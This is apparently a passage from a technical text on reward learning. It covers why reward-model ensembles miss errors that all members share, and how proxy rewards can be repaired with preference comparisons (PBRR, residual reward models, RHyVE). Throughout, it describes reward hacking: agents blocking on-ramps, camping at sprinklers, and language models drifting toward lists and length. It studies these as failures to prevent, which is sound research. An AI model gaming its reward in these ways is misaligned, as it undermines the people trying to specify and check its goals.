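Networks with the same design and the same data end up different only if something in their training is random, usually the initial weights and the order of the data. An engineer can add more randomness by training each network on its own resampled version of the data.

Pretraining can be another source of disagreement among reward networks for text. Such a network usually starts as a language model pretrained to predict text, which the engineer then fine-tunes on comparisons. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every member of their ensemble from the same pretrained network. Each member got a new random final layer and its own version of the data, in which each comparison counted either twice or not at all, with equal probability. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping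 or Herding?*, varied the pretraining too. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch, each with different initial weights and a different sample of text, and fine-tuned each copy five times.

The engineer then has to combine the members' scores. Suppose three networks score two answers to the same question (the figures are invented):

| Answer | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus one standard deviation |
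|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The mean favours answer A. The minimum and the penalised mean both favour answer B, because one network rates A very low.

Taking the minimum score across networks works only if the scores are on a common scale, and preference comparisons don't provide one. They determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so a network could add 10 to all its scores for that question and fit the data just as well. The minimum would then come from the other networks. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

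### Spread where the data run out

An ensemble differs most from the posterior of inverse reward design where training provides no evidence. The earlier example of observations with two numbers shows this, if every dirt square now has the observation exactly (1, 0), every grass square (3, 0) and every lava square (2, 5). Suppose the evidence has fixed the first weight at −1, which makes grass worth −3. As before, the second weight does not affect the reward for dirt or grass.

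The second weight is exactly as uncertain under the posterior as under the prior. If the prior is a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 20, lava's value has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 5 × 20 = 100. An agent that plans with the mean minus two standard deviations will value lava at −202 and avoid it.

We can replace the posterior with an ensemble whose members are also weighted sums. Their weights start out small and random, as is usual for networks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, and the second input is 0 on every training square, so the second weight keeps its initial value. The members' values for lava have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The mean minus two standard deviations is −3, the same as for grass, so the cautious agent is as willing to cross lava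 as grass.

Resampling the training squares makes no difference, because the second number is 0 in every resample. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all the weights a little at each step, makes the problem worse. It brings the second weight close to 0 in every member of the ensemble, so they all give lava a value of −2.

Deep networks are more complicated because training changes weights that also affect the response to lava. But the spread among the networks still comes from their initial weights and the data, and nothing makes it match anyone's uncertainty about lava. The prior's 20 was also a guess, but it was a guess about rewards, whereas engineers generally choose initial weights to make training run smoothly.

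In this example, starting the members with a standard deviation of 20 would reproduce the posterior, but large initial weights can make deep networks hard to train. An alternative is to add a fixed random function, called a *randomised prior function*, to each member and train the rest of the member so that the total fits the data. Gleave and Irving mention that ensembles have been criticised on theoretical grounds, and cite a 2018 paper on these functions by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer. If the fixed functions weight the second number with a standard deviation of 20, training does not change that part and the spread for lava returns to about 100. With images, someone still has to choose the random functions, which might vary more with shadows than with lava.

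### Errors that every member shares

Even a wide spread measures only some of an ensemble's errors. In an August 2026 preprint, Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that disagreement can measure from those it can't. In a simple version of their model, J networks score an answer whose true quality is q, and network j gives it the score

r_j = q + c + u_j

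Here c is an error that all the networks make on this answer, and u_j is network j's own error. Both average zero over the possible answers and are independent of each other. Averaging the J scores and measuring how far they lie from their average gives

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(u)

The shared error cancels from the disagreement because it moves every score by the same amount. Adding members reduces Var(u)/J but leaves Var(c) unchanged.

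Suppose one ensemble of five networks has Var(c) = 4 and Var(u) = 1. Its average score has an error variance of 4.2, and its expected disagreement is 0.8. A second ensemble of five has Var(c) = 0.1 and Var(u) = 10, which gives an error variance of 2.1 and an expected disagreement of 8. The second ensemble has ten times the disagreement, but its average score is more accurate.

No cleverer use of the scores can recover the shared error. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes only a few lines. Let e_j be the whole error of network j, so that r_j = q + e_j, and let h be any function that assigns a number to each answer. Now compare two possibilities:

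1. The true quality is q and network j's error is e_j.
2. The true quality is q + h and network j's error is e_j − h.

Under the second possibility, network j's score is (q + h) + (e_j − h) = q + e_j, which is the same as under the first. This holds for every network and every answer. Anything an engineer computes from the scores, including their mean, minimum, spread and correlations, is therefore the same in both cases, although the shared error differs by h. (Afrin and Shihab choose an h that averages zero, so that the errors still do too.)

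For example, h might be positive for answers written as lists and negative for the rest. The scores would be the same whether people prefer lists or all the networks overrate them. Adding more networks would not distinguish these cases, so the engineer needs evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about its errors.

A posterior can have the same weakness. In the earlier colour example, the candidates agreed about lava because of their form, not because of any evidence.

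### The effective size of an ensemble

When the members' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the *effective size* of the ensemble is

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

This is the number of networks with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. Five members count as five if ρ is 0 and as one if ρ is 1.

| Members | Effective size, ρ = 0.25 | Effective size, ρ = 0.65 |
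|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.60 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2.29 | 1.36 |
| 8 | 2.91 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 3.88 | 1.53 |

With ρ at 0.65, doubling the ensemble from four networks to eight raises its effective size by less than a tenth of an independent network, and no number of networks can raise it to 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The 0.65 comes from a rough fit to two of the reward networks that Afrin and Shihab studied. In another of their tests, an ensemble of four networks from three model families had an effective size of about 1.5.

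The effective size matters most when something searches for high scores. Suppose a language model writes K answers and the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. Part of that answer's score is probably error. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v ln K), where v is the error variance of the average score. This bound excludes any error that is the same for every answer to the question.

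For 32 answers, this bound is 2.63 for a single network, in units of one network's standard deviation. Four networks with independent errors would halve it to 1.32. With ρ at 0.65, four networks reduce it only to 2.26.

### Measuring the shared error from outside

Afrin and Shihab needed a stand-in for true quality to estimate these correlations. In most of their tests, they used a reward network outside the ensemble. They subtract its score from every member's score, so its noise counts as a shared error. In a simulation where the true error variance was 0.625, a stand-in with a noise variance of 1 raised the estimate to 1.626.

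Two stand-ins can fix this if their errors are independent. The researchers measure the ensemble's error against each one and take the covariance of the two measurements, so that the noise averages out. In the simulation, this gave 0.623.

With real networks, independence is harder to justify. On school maths problems, the scores of two stand-ins from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42. On open-ended questions the correlation was −0.21, so the two stand-ins tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders. A stand-in could also share the ensemble's mistakes, and the measurement would then miss them.

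Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, a bound on how far the chosen answer could fall short of the best one available. They tested it on the maths problems, where an answer key gives the true quality, and estimated the error variance from 80 pairs of answers. The median estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. The bound therefore took its largest possible value in all 855 cases, which made the certificate uninformative. The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs.

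### Disagreement as a guide to mistakes

Even if disagreement can't reveal shared errors, it might still help an engineer choose which comparisons to ask people about. Gleave and Irving tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used their ensemble to choose up to 4,096 comparisons from about 93,000 that people had already labelled. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and chose the one that seemed most informative.

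One selection rule chose the comparison on which the members disagreed most. Another picked a member at random and chose the comparison containing the summary that member rated highest. A third ignored disagreement and chose the comparison where the predicted preference was closest to even. None did significantly better than choosing at random. (Gleave and Irving point out that choosing from existing pairs may understate the benefit, since newly written pairs could be more informative.)

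They then checked whether disagreement tracked error. They trained a separate network on the full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure how far the ensemble was from the right probability on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members, where disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error.

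The ensemble's averaged predictions were still well calibrated. When it gave a summary an 80% chance of being preferred, people preferred it about 80% of the time. This calibration covers total uncertainty, including cases where people are divided. Disagreement among the networks is supposed to isolate the uncertainty that more data would remove, but it did this poorly here.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained network. They say that staying close to that network reduces the number of comparisons needed but leaves little room for the members to differ. Christiano and colleagues (2017) had found that a similar method helped in about three-quarters of the simulated robotics and Atari tasks they tried. The test could also have missed some errors because its "truth" came from another reward network, and any mistake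 that network shared with the ensemble would have counted as correct.

A small experiment by Afrin and Shihab was inconclusive. They trained language models on comparisons that the ensemble had labelled, using either the questions its networks disagreed on most or a random selection. Over three paired training runs, choosing by disagreement raised the score from a separate reward network by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 compared with random selection. The 95% confidence interval for the average increase is −0.023 to 0.069, which includes both no effect and a useful one.

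### Ensembles against reward hacking

An ensemble that doesn't reveal where its errors are could still protect against reward hacking if combining the scores cancels enough of those errors. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used synthetic preference labels to compare the mean score, the worst-case score and the mean with a penalty for spread. According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, the two more cautious methods, the worst case and the penalised mean, could substantially reduce overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy.

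Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, writing summaries consistent with a news article, they trained reward networks on examples labelled for factual consistency. They had 25 reward networks for each task and model size, which let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a *pretrain ensemble* came from different pretraining runs, while those of a *finetune ensemble* shared a pretraining run and differed only in fine-tuning.

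All 25 networks scored about equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones for Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each network chose the best of 16 answers, two networks from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task.

Pretraining diversity improved the selection of Reddit summaries. The researchers used the largest networks to pick one summary from several candidates, then used a bigger reward network to compare it with an ordinary summary from the same language model. Summaries picked by pretrain ensembles won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 85.3% for single networks. The ensemble figures use the mean of the members' scores. Other ways of combining the scores made little difference, though taking the minimum was generally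 worse.

The judge had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a model that had not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single networks. But when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model for a higher reward, the evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking than the one with the first judge.

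They also found changes in the trained models' behaviour that no ensemble prevented:

- About half of the assistant's answers became lists. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

The members of the pretrain ensembles shared these mistakes. Training against single members led to the same kinds of change, although only three of the five produced as many lists as the ensemble did. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the networks disagree usefully near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that training pushes the language model far from this boundary, where the networks all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Similarly, the members of the toy ensemble all valued lava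 at about −2.

Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining scores more directly. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems, and an ensemble of five reward networks chose one answer per problem. Only 44 problems had a correct answer among their 32 answers. The counts below are calculated from the proportions they report.

| Rule for choosing | Problems with a correct choice |
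|---|---|
| Best single network | 9 |
| CARE, a model of shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Plain mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a penalty for spread | 13 |
| Weights based on the errors' covariances | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean. Three beat it by one problem, with a confidence interval from about two problems fewer to five more, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. Ensembles of five networks did choose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single networks, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and they overestimated the quality of their choices less.

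### Ten output layers on one network

Measured disagreement also depends on how much of the network the members share. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) report how much ten identically configured reward models differed when scoring the same answers from 1 to 20. The table gives the mean variance across the ten models, first for the preferred answer's score and then for the difference between the preferred and rejected answers' scores.

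| Test set | Variance of the score | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, but much of that variance comes from models that score both answers to a question higher or lower than the other models do. In reasoning, the difference between the two answers' scores has almost no variance across models, and that difference determines which answer wins.

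*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) evidently describes the same experiment. Both papers show the same example, a question about who created Superman, and the same lowest median variance of 3.81, so they should count as one measurement.

The 2025 paper's appendix also shows that the ten models were less separate than the term "independently trained" suggests. The researchers partly trained one reward network, froze everything except its output layer, and attached nine more output layers. Each output layer computes a weighted sum of the same 2,048 features, so the ten models have only 20,480 trainable weights in total. Like the posterior over weights on a frozen encoder, their disagreement doesn't reflect errors in the features.

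In their 2024 paper, Banerjee and colleagues subtract a weighted average score for the question from each answer's score, then divide the result by the variance across the ensemble. This differs from a simple penalty for disagreement because it scales down a score's influence when the members disagree about it. They aim to lower the probability that training makes a language model worse than its *reference policy*, the model it started from.

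They tested this with an ensemble of 20 reward models on Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. A separate reward model trained on human preferences supplied the "true" reward. The probability of ending up worse than the reference policy was:

| How far training could move the model | Ordinary training | Penalty for variance | Division by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.277 | 0.267 | 0.070 |
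| 2 | 0.472 | 0.462 | 0.058 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.623 | 0.047 |

The penalty, which uses the best setting from Coste and colleagues, made almost no difference, but dividing by the variance greatly reduced the risk. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, dividing clearly helped only when training could move the model further. At the largest distance, the risk was 0.247 with division and 0.378 with ordinary training.

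The theory behind the method assumes that the reward estimates scatter around the true reward. A shared error breaks this assumption, and dividing by the variance could then do harm. For example, if every reward network overrates lists by the same amount, the variance for lists is small, so the division gives their inflated scores more influence. The experiment would reveal the harm only if the separate reward model didn't also overrate lists.

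### Looking for disagreement and training for it

ReQueST, a method by Reddy and colleagues (2020), actively searches for disagreement. The suggestion that a robot arm should request new feature traces where its networks differ has a similar aim.

An ensemble can help choose questions even when its disagreement is too small for cautious planning. In the two-number example, the ensemble's standard deviation for lava was only 0.5, too small to keep the robot away. But it was 0 for dirt and grass, so a robot that asks about the largest disagreement would still ask about lava first. One answer from Alice could then settle lava's value. With weight decay, the members would agree about lava too, and the robot would have no reason to ask. In either case, someone has to supply or generate an image of lava to ask about. Gleave and Irving's results suggest that even the ranking of disagreements can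 be poor when the members share a pretrained network.

Another approach, used by Lee and colleagues (2022), is to train the members to disagree on unlabelled data. In the CoinRun example, two reward networks could both learn to reward reaching the right-hand end instead of getting the coin. An engineer could add unlabelled levels with the coin on the left, and a training term that encourages the networks to score those levels differently. If both networks still have to fit the original levels, one might now reward getting the coin and the other reaching the right-hand end. A single label on one of the new levels would show which network is correct.

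This can turn a shared error into a visible disagreement, but only on the kinds of input that the unlabelled data contain. The size of the disagreement also no longer measures uncertainty. In the lava example, the second weight has no effect on the training squares, so the extra term could push the members' values for lava apart without limit. The engineer would have to set a limit, which would serve the same purpose as the prior's standard deviation of 20.

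The ensemble members must also be able to differ. If they share a frozen encoder that gives lava and dirt the same features, no extra training term can make them disagree about lava without also disagreeing about dirt.

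## Correcting a designed reward with a neural network

An engineer who trusts most of Alice's reward function doesn't have to replace it. She can keep the function as written and train a neural network to predict only its error:

corrected reward = proxy + g

Here g is the network's output for one step (a state, the action taken there and the next state). If g is 0 everywhere, the agent's reward is Alice's proxy. In principle this form can express any true reward, because g can be the difference between the true reward and the proxy. That difference may also be much simpler to learn than the whole reward. For Alice's robot, g only has to subtract a large number for lava, while a network that learns the whole reward from scratch also has to learn about targets, dirt and grass.

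*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) presents a version of this idea called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), which treats both a designed reward and preference comparisons as evidence.

### One round of repair

PBRR needs a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that is acceptable but may be far from the best. It could be a set of rules of thumb, or a policy that imitates a few expert demonstrations. Each round has four steps:

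1. Train an agent on the current corrected reward. In the first round, this is the proxy itself.
2. Record trajectories from this agent and from the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare pairs of trajectories, one from each source.
4. Train g again on all the comparisons so far, and add it to the original proxy.

A policy trained on the current reward tends to learn behaviour that the reward overrates, and the reference policy provides ordinary behaviour to compare it with. For example, if a traffic controller has learned to keep the average speed high by blocking a motorway's on-ramp, comparing this with normal driving exposes the problem.

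To fit g, the researchers minimise a loss with three terms:

- **Preference loss.** This is low when the corrected reward makes the person's choices probable. It uses the same formula for the probability of a ranking as Bayesian REX, with β set to 1.
- **Penalty on correctly ranked pairs.** If the original proxy already agreed with the person about a pair, the loss adds the square of g's total over each of the two trajectories. This discourages the network from changing parts of the proxy that seem to work.
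- **Penalty on preferred trajectories in wrongly ranked pairs.** If the proxy disagreed with the person, the loss adds the square of g's total over the preferred trajectory only. Lowering the rejected trajectory carries no penalty.

The weight on both penalties is 10 divided by the number of pairs the proxy ranked correctly. It shrinks as comparisons accumulate, so the preference loss can eventually override a mistaken assumption about the proxy.

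### Lowering one score or raising the other

Suppose the proxy gives the agent's trajectory a return of 10 and the reference trajectory a return of 6, but the person prefers the reference trajectory. Under the proxy alone, the probability of that choice is 1 / (1 + e^4), or about 0.02. If g lowers the agent's return by 7, the returns become 3 and 6, and the probability rises to 1 / (1 + e^−3), or about 0.95.

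The network could also add 7 points to the reference trajectory. The returns would then be 10 and 13, with the same gap of 3 and the same probability of 0.95, so the preference loss is equal for both corrections. But adding the points incurs a penalty of 7² = 49, multiplied by its weight, while subtracting them incurs none.

The choice between subtracting and adding affects what the agent does next. Suppose a third trajectory, which nobody has compared yet, has a proxy return of 8 and is truly the best of the three. After the subtraction, the returns are 3, 6 and 8, so the agent tries the new trajectory in the next round. After the addition, they are 10, 13 and 8, so the agent copies the reference policy. The next comparisons would then pit the reference policy against an imitation of it, and the agent might never find the best trajectory.

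The penalty can also help locate the error. In the earlier lava example, Alice's proxy gives the lava crossing 17 points and the detour 10, but Alice would prefer the detour. Either taking 10 points off lava or adding 1.43 points to every square of dirt would give her choice a probability of 0.95. The dirt correction works because the detour has seven more dirt squares than the crossing, but it would make each square worth 0.43 points, so the robot could earn reward by driving around on dirt. It also adds 14.3 points to the preferred route, for a penalty of about 204 before weighting. Lowering lava leaves that route's reward unchanged, so it incurs no penalty.

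Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues justify the preference for lowering scores by arguing that reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too generous. In one well-known example, an agent in a racing game circles through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race. Alice's function is also too generous, because it gives lava 0 instead of −100.

### Tests on proxies that fail

The researchers used four simulated tasks from an existing set of reward-hacking benchmarks.

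| Task | Numbers per observation | What the proxy teaches the agent | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 36 | To stay at a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered | 361 |
| Merging traffic | 50 | To block the on-ramp and keep the average speed high | 361 |
| Insulin dosing | 96 | To save money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Pandemic lockdowns | 312 | To keep strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

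The simulator, rather than a person, labelled each pair of trajectories using the true reward, with some randomness, because thousands of expert judgements would have cost too much. PBRR produces this many pairs by matching every recorded trajectory from the agent with every one from the reference policy. In the pandemic task, 79 trajectories from each give 6,241 pairs.

One baseline trains on the uncorrected proxy and penalises the agent for acting too differently from the reference policy. This baseline has an advantage, because the researchers used the true reward to choose the best of several penalties proposed by Laidlaw and colleagues (2024). Two others learn a reward from scratch. One uses the same kind of penalty, and the other uses an ensemble of five reward networks and collects preferences on the pairs where the networks disagree most. The last two learn a correction with the preference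 loss alone, one with a penalty for leaving the reference policy and one without. The version without the penalty follows *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments are described later in this section.

Over three random seeds, PBRR matched or beat every baseline by the end of training in all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. After two reward updates, it was well ahead in every task except traffic, where the ensemble trained from scratch did equally well. The researchers then ran the main methods with six more seeds, mostly for fewer rounds. PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no baseline was significantly better than PBRR after the first comparisons.

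Removing both penalties from the loss made PBRR less stable and lowered its scores in every task. In the tomato grid, the network then gave high rewards to the steps the reference policy took, so the agent visited the same few tomatoes and neglected the rest. Removing just one penalty made results worse only in the pandemic and insulin tasks.

The insulin dosing task also tested the assumption that proxies are too generous. Its proxy penalises good treatment for being expensive, so it rates some of the best behaviour too low. PBRR still beat the baselines. It also repaired three proxies that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh, although in the tomato grid this took more comparisons than before.

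These results depend on the size and training settings of the reward networks, which the researchers chose using comparisons that included trajectories from an agent trained on the true reward. A designer without the true reward would have to choose them another way. The researchers used this method both for corrections and for rewards learned from scratch, so it doesn't obviously favour PBRR.

### More training on the repaired reward

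A repaired reward should still work when used to train a new agent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this with new random seeds and longer training. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training gave the same or better results. In insulin dosing, the new agents did well at first but got worse when training continued far beyond the number of steps used during the repair.

A likely explanation is that the comparisons had corrected the reward only for the kinds of behaviour that agents reached in that number of steps. Further training could then find behaviour that the reward still overrated. The researchers recommend training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is a sensible precaution, but it puts a limit on the reward's use that isn't part of the reward itself. An engineer who trained a stronger agent or used a more efficient algorithm might reach overrated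 behaviour without taking more steps.

### What the guarantees cover

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that PBRR's cumulative regret, the total return lost over all rounds of learning, grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, the bound is about 10 times as large, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

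The bounds assume that a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features. They also apply only to a version of PBRR that checks whether the usual comparison, between the agent and the reference policy, is informative enough. This version keeps track of the policies that could still be the best and finds the two whose features differ most in ways that earlier comparisons haven't tested. If the usual comparison would be much less informative than comparing those two, it compares those two instead.

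With neural rewards, this check is intractable, so the researchers switched it off in the four benchmark tasks. The regret bounds therefore don't cover the version they tested there. (They tried the version with the check in three random problems with six states each, where regret grew more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds over the second half of training.)

Another of their theorems applies without the check and guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. But the theorem assumes that people never make mistakes, that they judge trajectories by how far each falls short of optimal behaviour, and that the corrected reward matches every comparison. The simulated labels in the experiments were noisy and based on total returns.

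### One proxy instead of a posterior

The researchers give practical reasons for starting with one reward function instead of a distribution. Designers can write a reward function but may find it hard to state a prior over all possible rewards, and learned priors may be brittle. Methods that measure uncertainty precisely have worked in small problems with discrete states, but it is unclear how to make them work in complex ones. Rougher measures of uncertainty have brought only modest benefits when training language models.

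The PBRR paper also points out that inverse reward design needs a proxy that leads to near-optimal behaviour. The original method requires this only in the training environment, but the paper's benchmark proxies fail in the environments they were written for. If the original method took the traffic proxy as evidence, it would infer that the designer probably wanted the on-ramp blocked. PBRR avoids this error by having a person, or in these tests a simulator, judge the resulting behaviour.

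The drawback is that a single corrected reward doesn't show where it is uncertain. If the training environment contains no lava, no comparison will involve lava, and g's value for it will depend on how the network happens to extrapolate. The corrected reward would still give lava one definite number, just as it does for dirt. A robot can't use that number to plan for the worst case, because doing so requires a range of possible rewards.

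A lack of uncertainty can also stop the repair too early. Suppose the example with corrected returns of 3, 6 and 8 had one more trajectory, which has a proxy return of 5 but is truly the best. The agent takes the trajectory worth 8, and the person prefers it to the reference trajectory worth 6. The proxy ranks these two the same way, so the loss discourages any further change, and the agent has no reason to try the added trajectory. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example of how PBRR can fail without its additional check.

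An engineer could train several correction networks and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty. This approach would have the same weaknesses as reward ensembles, including errors that all members share.

### Corrections for robot arms

Cao and colleagues' residual reward model for robotics also adds a network's output to an existing reward, but it has no reference policy and no penalties for particular trajectories. People compare short segments of behaviour, each 50 steps long in the main experiments. The network takes the state, the action and the existing reward as inputs, and can raise or lower each step's reward by at most 1 point. If the existing reward varies too widely for such small corrections to matter, the method scales it down first.

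The derivation starts from Bayes' rule. The prior over true rewards is a bell curve centred on the designed reward, and the comparisons provide the likelihood. The most probable reward is then the one that minimises

preference loss + g² / (2σ²)

where σ is the width of the bell curve. The method keeps this one reward and discards the rest of the posterior. (In practice, the researchers replaced the squared term with the 1-point limit.)

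This prior treats a designed reward differently from inverse reward design, in which Alice's function is no evidence about lava. Her function gives lava a value of 0, so a bell curve centred on it makes 0 the most probable value for lava, as if she had considered lava and decided it was harmless. The 1-point limit also makes large errors hard to fix. Even with some scaling, it could prevent the network from giving a single square of lava anything like −100.

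The tests covered four simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button and opening a door, and two in which a simulated robot learns to walk. Two of the arm tasks also had versions with camera images. The researchers tried three sources for the existing reward:

- a simple formula written by hand, such as the distance from the robot's hand to the object plus the distance from the object to its goal, with a minus sign
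- code written by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, from a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward
- a reward network trained on demonstrations

With all three, the corrected rewards led to faster learning than PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from comparisons alone. GPT-5's rewards worked best for the arm when it had direct measurements of the objects' positions. For walking, they worked less well than a formula that only rewarded staying upright. GPT-5's reward for a two-legged walker summed separate points for speed, posture and height, so a robot that stood still at the right height received half the maximum. The simulator's own reward multiplies posture by a term for speed, so standing still earns much less. The correction network first had to cancel the reward for standing still before the robot could benefit from GPT-5's reward.

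### Correcting a reward with camera images

In the image tasks, each observation consisted of a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture (12,288 numbers), the position of the robot's hand and how far its gripper was open. The hand-written reward didn't use the picture, and subtracted 1 point whenever the hand left a corridor from its starting position to the object's starting position and on to the goal. GPT-5's reward also used only the hand's position, the object's starting position and the goal.

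The correction network used the picture, through an encoder trained along with the agent. Agents trained on the written rewards alone had success rates near 0%, because those rewards didn't measure whether the object had moved. Agents solved both tasks with corrections learned from 5,000 comparisons for pressing a button and 10,000 for sweeping an object into a hole.

These experiments combine a designed reward with learned features and camera images. But the comparisons provided most of the information about the goal, and the tests didn't include anything that, like lava, was absent from training. The experiments show that a robot can learn from the correction what the designer left out when someone supplies comparisons about it.

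Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka Panda robot arm, which located a cube using a printed marker. The table compares success rates at the last training stage they tested, each averaged over 100 trials.

| Task | Reward learned from scratch (PEBBLE) | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cube | 95% | 100% |
| Push the cube to a goal | 90% | 95% |
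| Pick up the cube and move it to a goal | 0% | 95% |

The comparisons used to train these policies came from the simulator's true reward. In a separate experiment, five volunteers made 400 comparisons for a simulated arm opening a window, and the corrected reward again led to faster learning. To help with close cases, the interface showed the volunteers each segment's total reward, apparently calculated from the true reward. A designer with only a faulty proxy couldn't provide that guide.

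### When to repair and when to start again

The tomato grid shows how starting from a proxy can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After about 1,800 comparisons, the ensemble trained from scratch had learned that visiting more tomato squares was better, so it rewarded every entry to such a square. The agent stayed at a single tomato and kept collecting the reward. The proxy already counted only first visits, and its only error concerned the sprinkler.

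But starting from the proxy didn't stop the agent from heading for the sprinkler when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the residual method in the same grid. Its trajectories differed mainly in how many tomatoes they passed on the way, so the network learned to raise the reward for those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the others. The researchers suspect that the method does better on robot arms because the existing rewards already move the arm towards its goal.

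PBRR avoids this problem partly because its comparisons include a different kind of behaviour, which comes from the reference policy. That policy doesn't have to be good, since replacing it with a randomly initialised one left the results largely unchanged. With PBRR's loss but not its comparisons, the residual method did worse than PBRR in every task except traffic.

The proxy must contain some information. With a random neural network as the proxy, PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance in the tomato grid, and the researchers suggest learning from scratch in such cases. A consistently wrong proxy can be easier to repair. When Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of their hand-written reward, the robot still learned to press the button every time, because the network could learn that low values meant good behaviour. When the task was unlocking a door, the robot learned more slowly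 with the reversed reward than PEBBLE did without any proxy.

A useful proxy helps most when comparisons are few or unreliable. In the button task, the researchers reduced the number of comparisons from 50 to 5 at a time, or collected them a quarter as often. PEBBLE's success rate dropped below 60%, while corrections to the hand-written and GPT-5 rewards kept it at 85% or more. They also tested deliberately wrong answers, with a different from-scratch method as the baseline:

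| Share of comparisons reversed | From scratch | Corrected hand-written reward | Corrected GPT-5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.0% | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| 15% | 2.3% | 46.0% | 48.7% |

A correction can work despite some bad comparisons because the original reward still guides the robot. This helps only where the original reward is roughly right. If Alice's proxy sends the robot into lava, the comparisons have to be good enough to correct it.

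### Rewards as hypotheses in RHyVE

Language models can write several reward functions for one task, and an engineer then has to choose one. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, call these candidates "reward hypotheses". RHyVE estimates which candidate would improve the current policy most over a short period of training. It doesn't infer a posterior over true rewards, although the term "hypotheses" suggests one.

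RHyVE copies a partly trained agent once for each candidate reward, usually three times. It trains each copy briefly on its own candidate, then scores all the copies by the same measure of success at the task. It repeats this at a few points during training. If one candidate wins consistently, the agent trains on it throughout. If one wins early and another later, the agent switches between them. If the results are unclear, RHyVE doesn't force a switch.

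RHyVE uses the common measure of success in place of the true reward, so someone must already have a way to measure what the designer wants. It therefore addresses the different question of how to reach a known goal efficiently. A reward for small signs of progress may help an inexperienced agent that never completes the task, even though it would mislead a more capable one.

The main test was FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task in which success is rare at first. At the earliest point tested, no trial length gave a reliable winner. Later results depended on trial length. At one point, one candidate reliably won in trials of 50 and 100 updates, while another reliably won in trials of 400. At the last point, no trial length gave a reliable winner by the researchers' criterion.

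They then compared several schedules using hand-designed candidates and eight random seeds. A warm-up schedule first rewards small signs of progress, then switches to a reward closer to the task.

| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward throughout, with extra training equal to the cost of the trials | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up of 50, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
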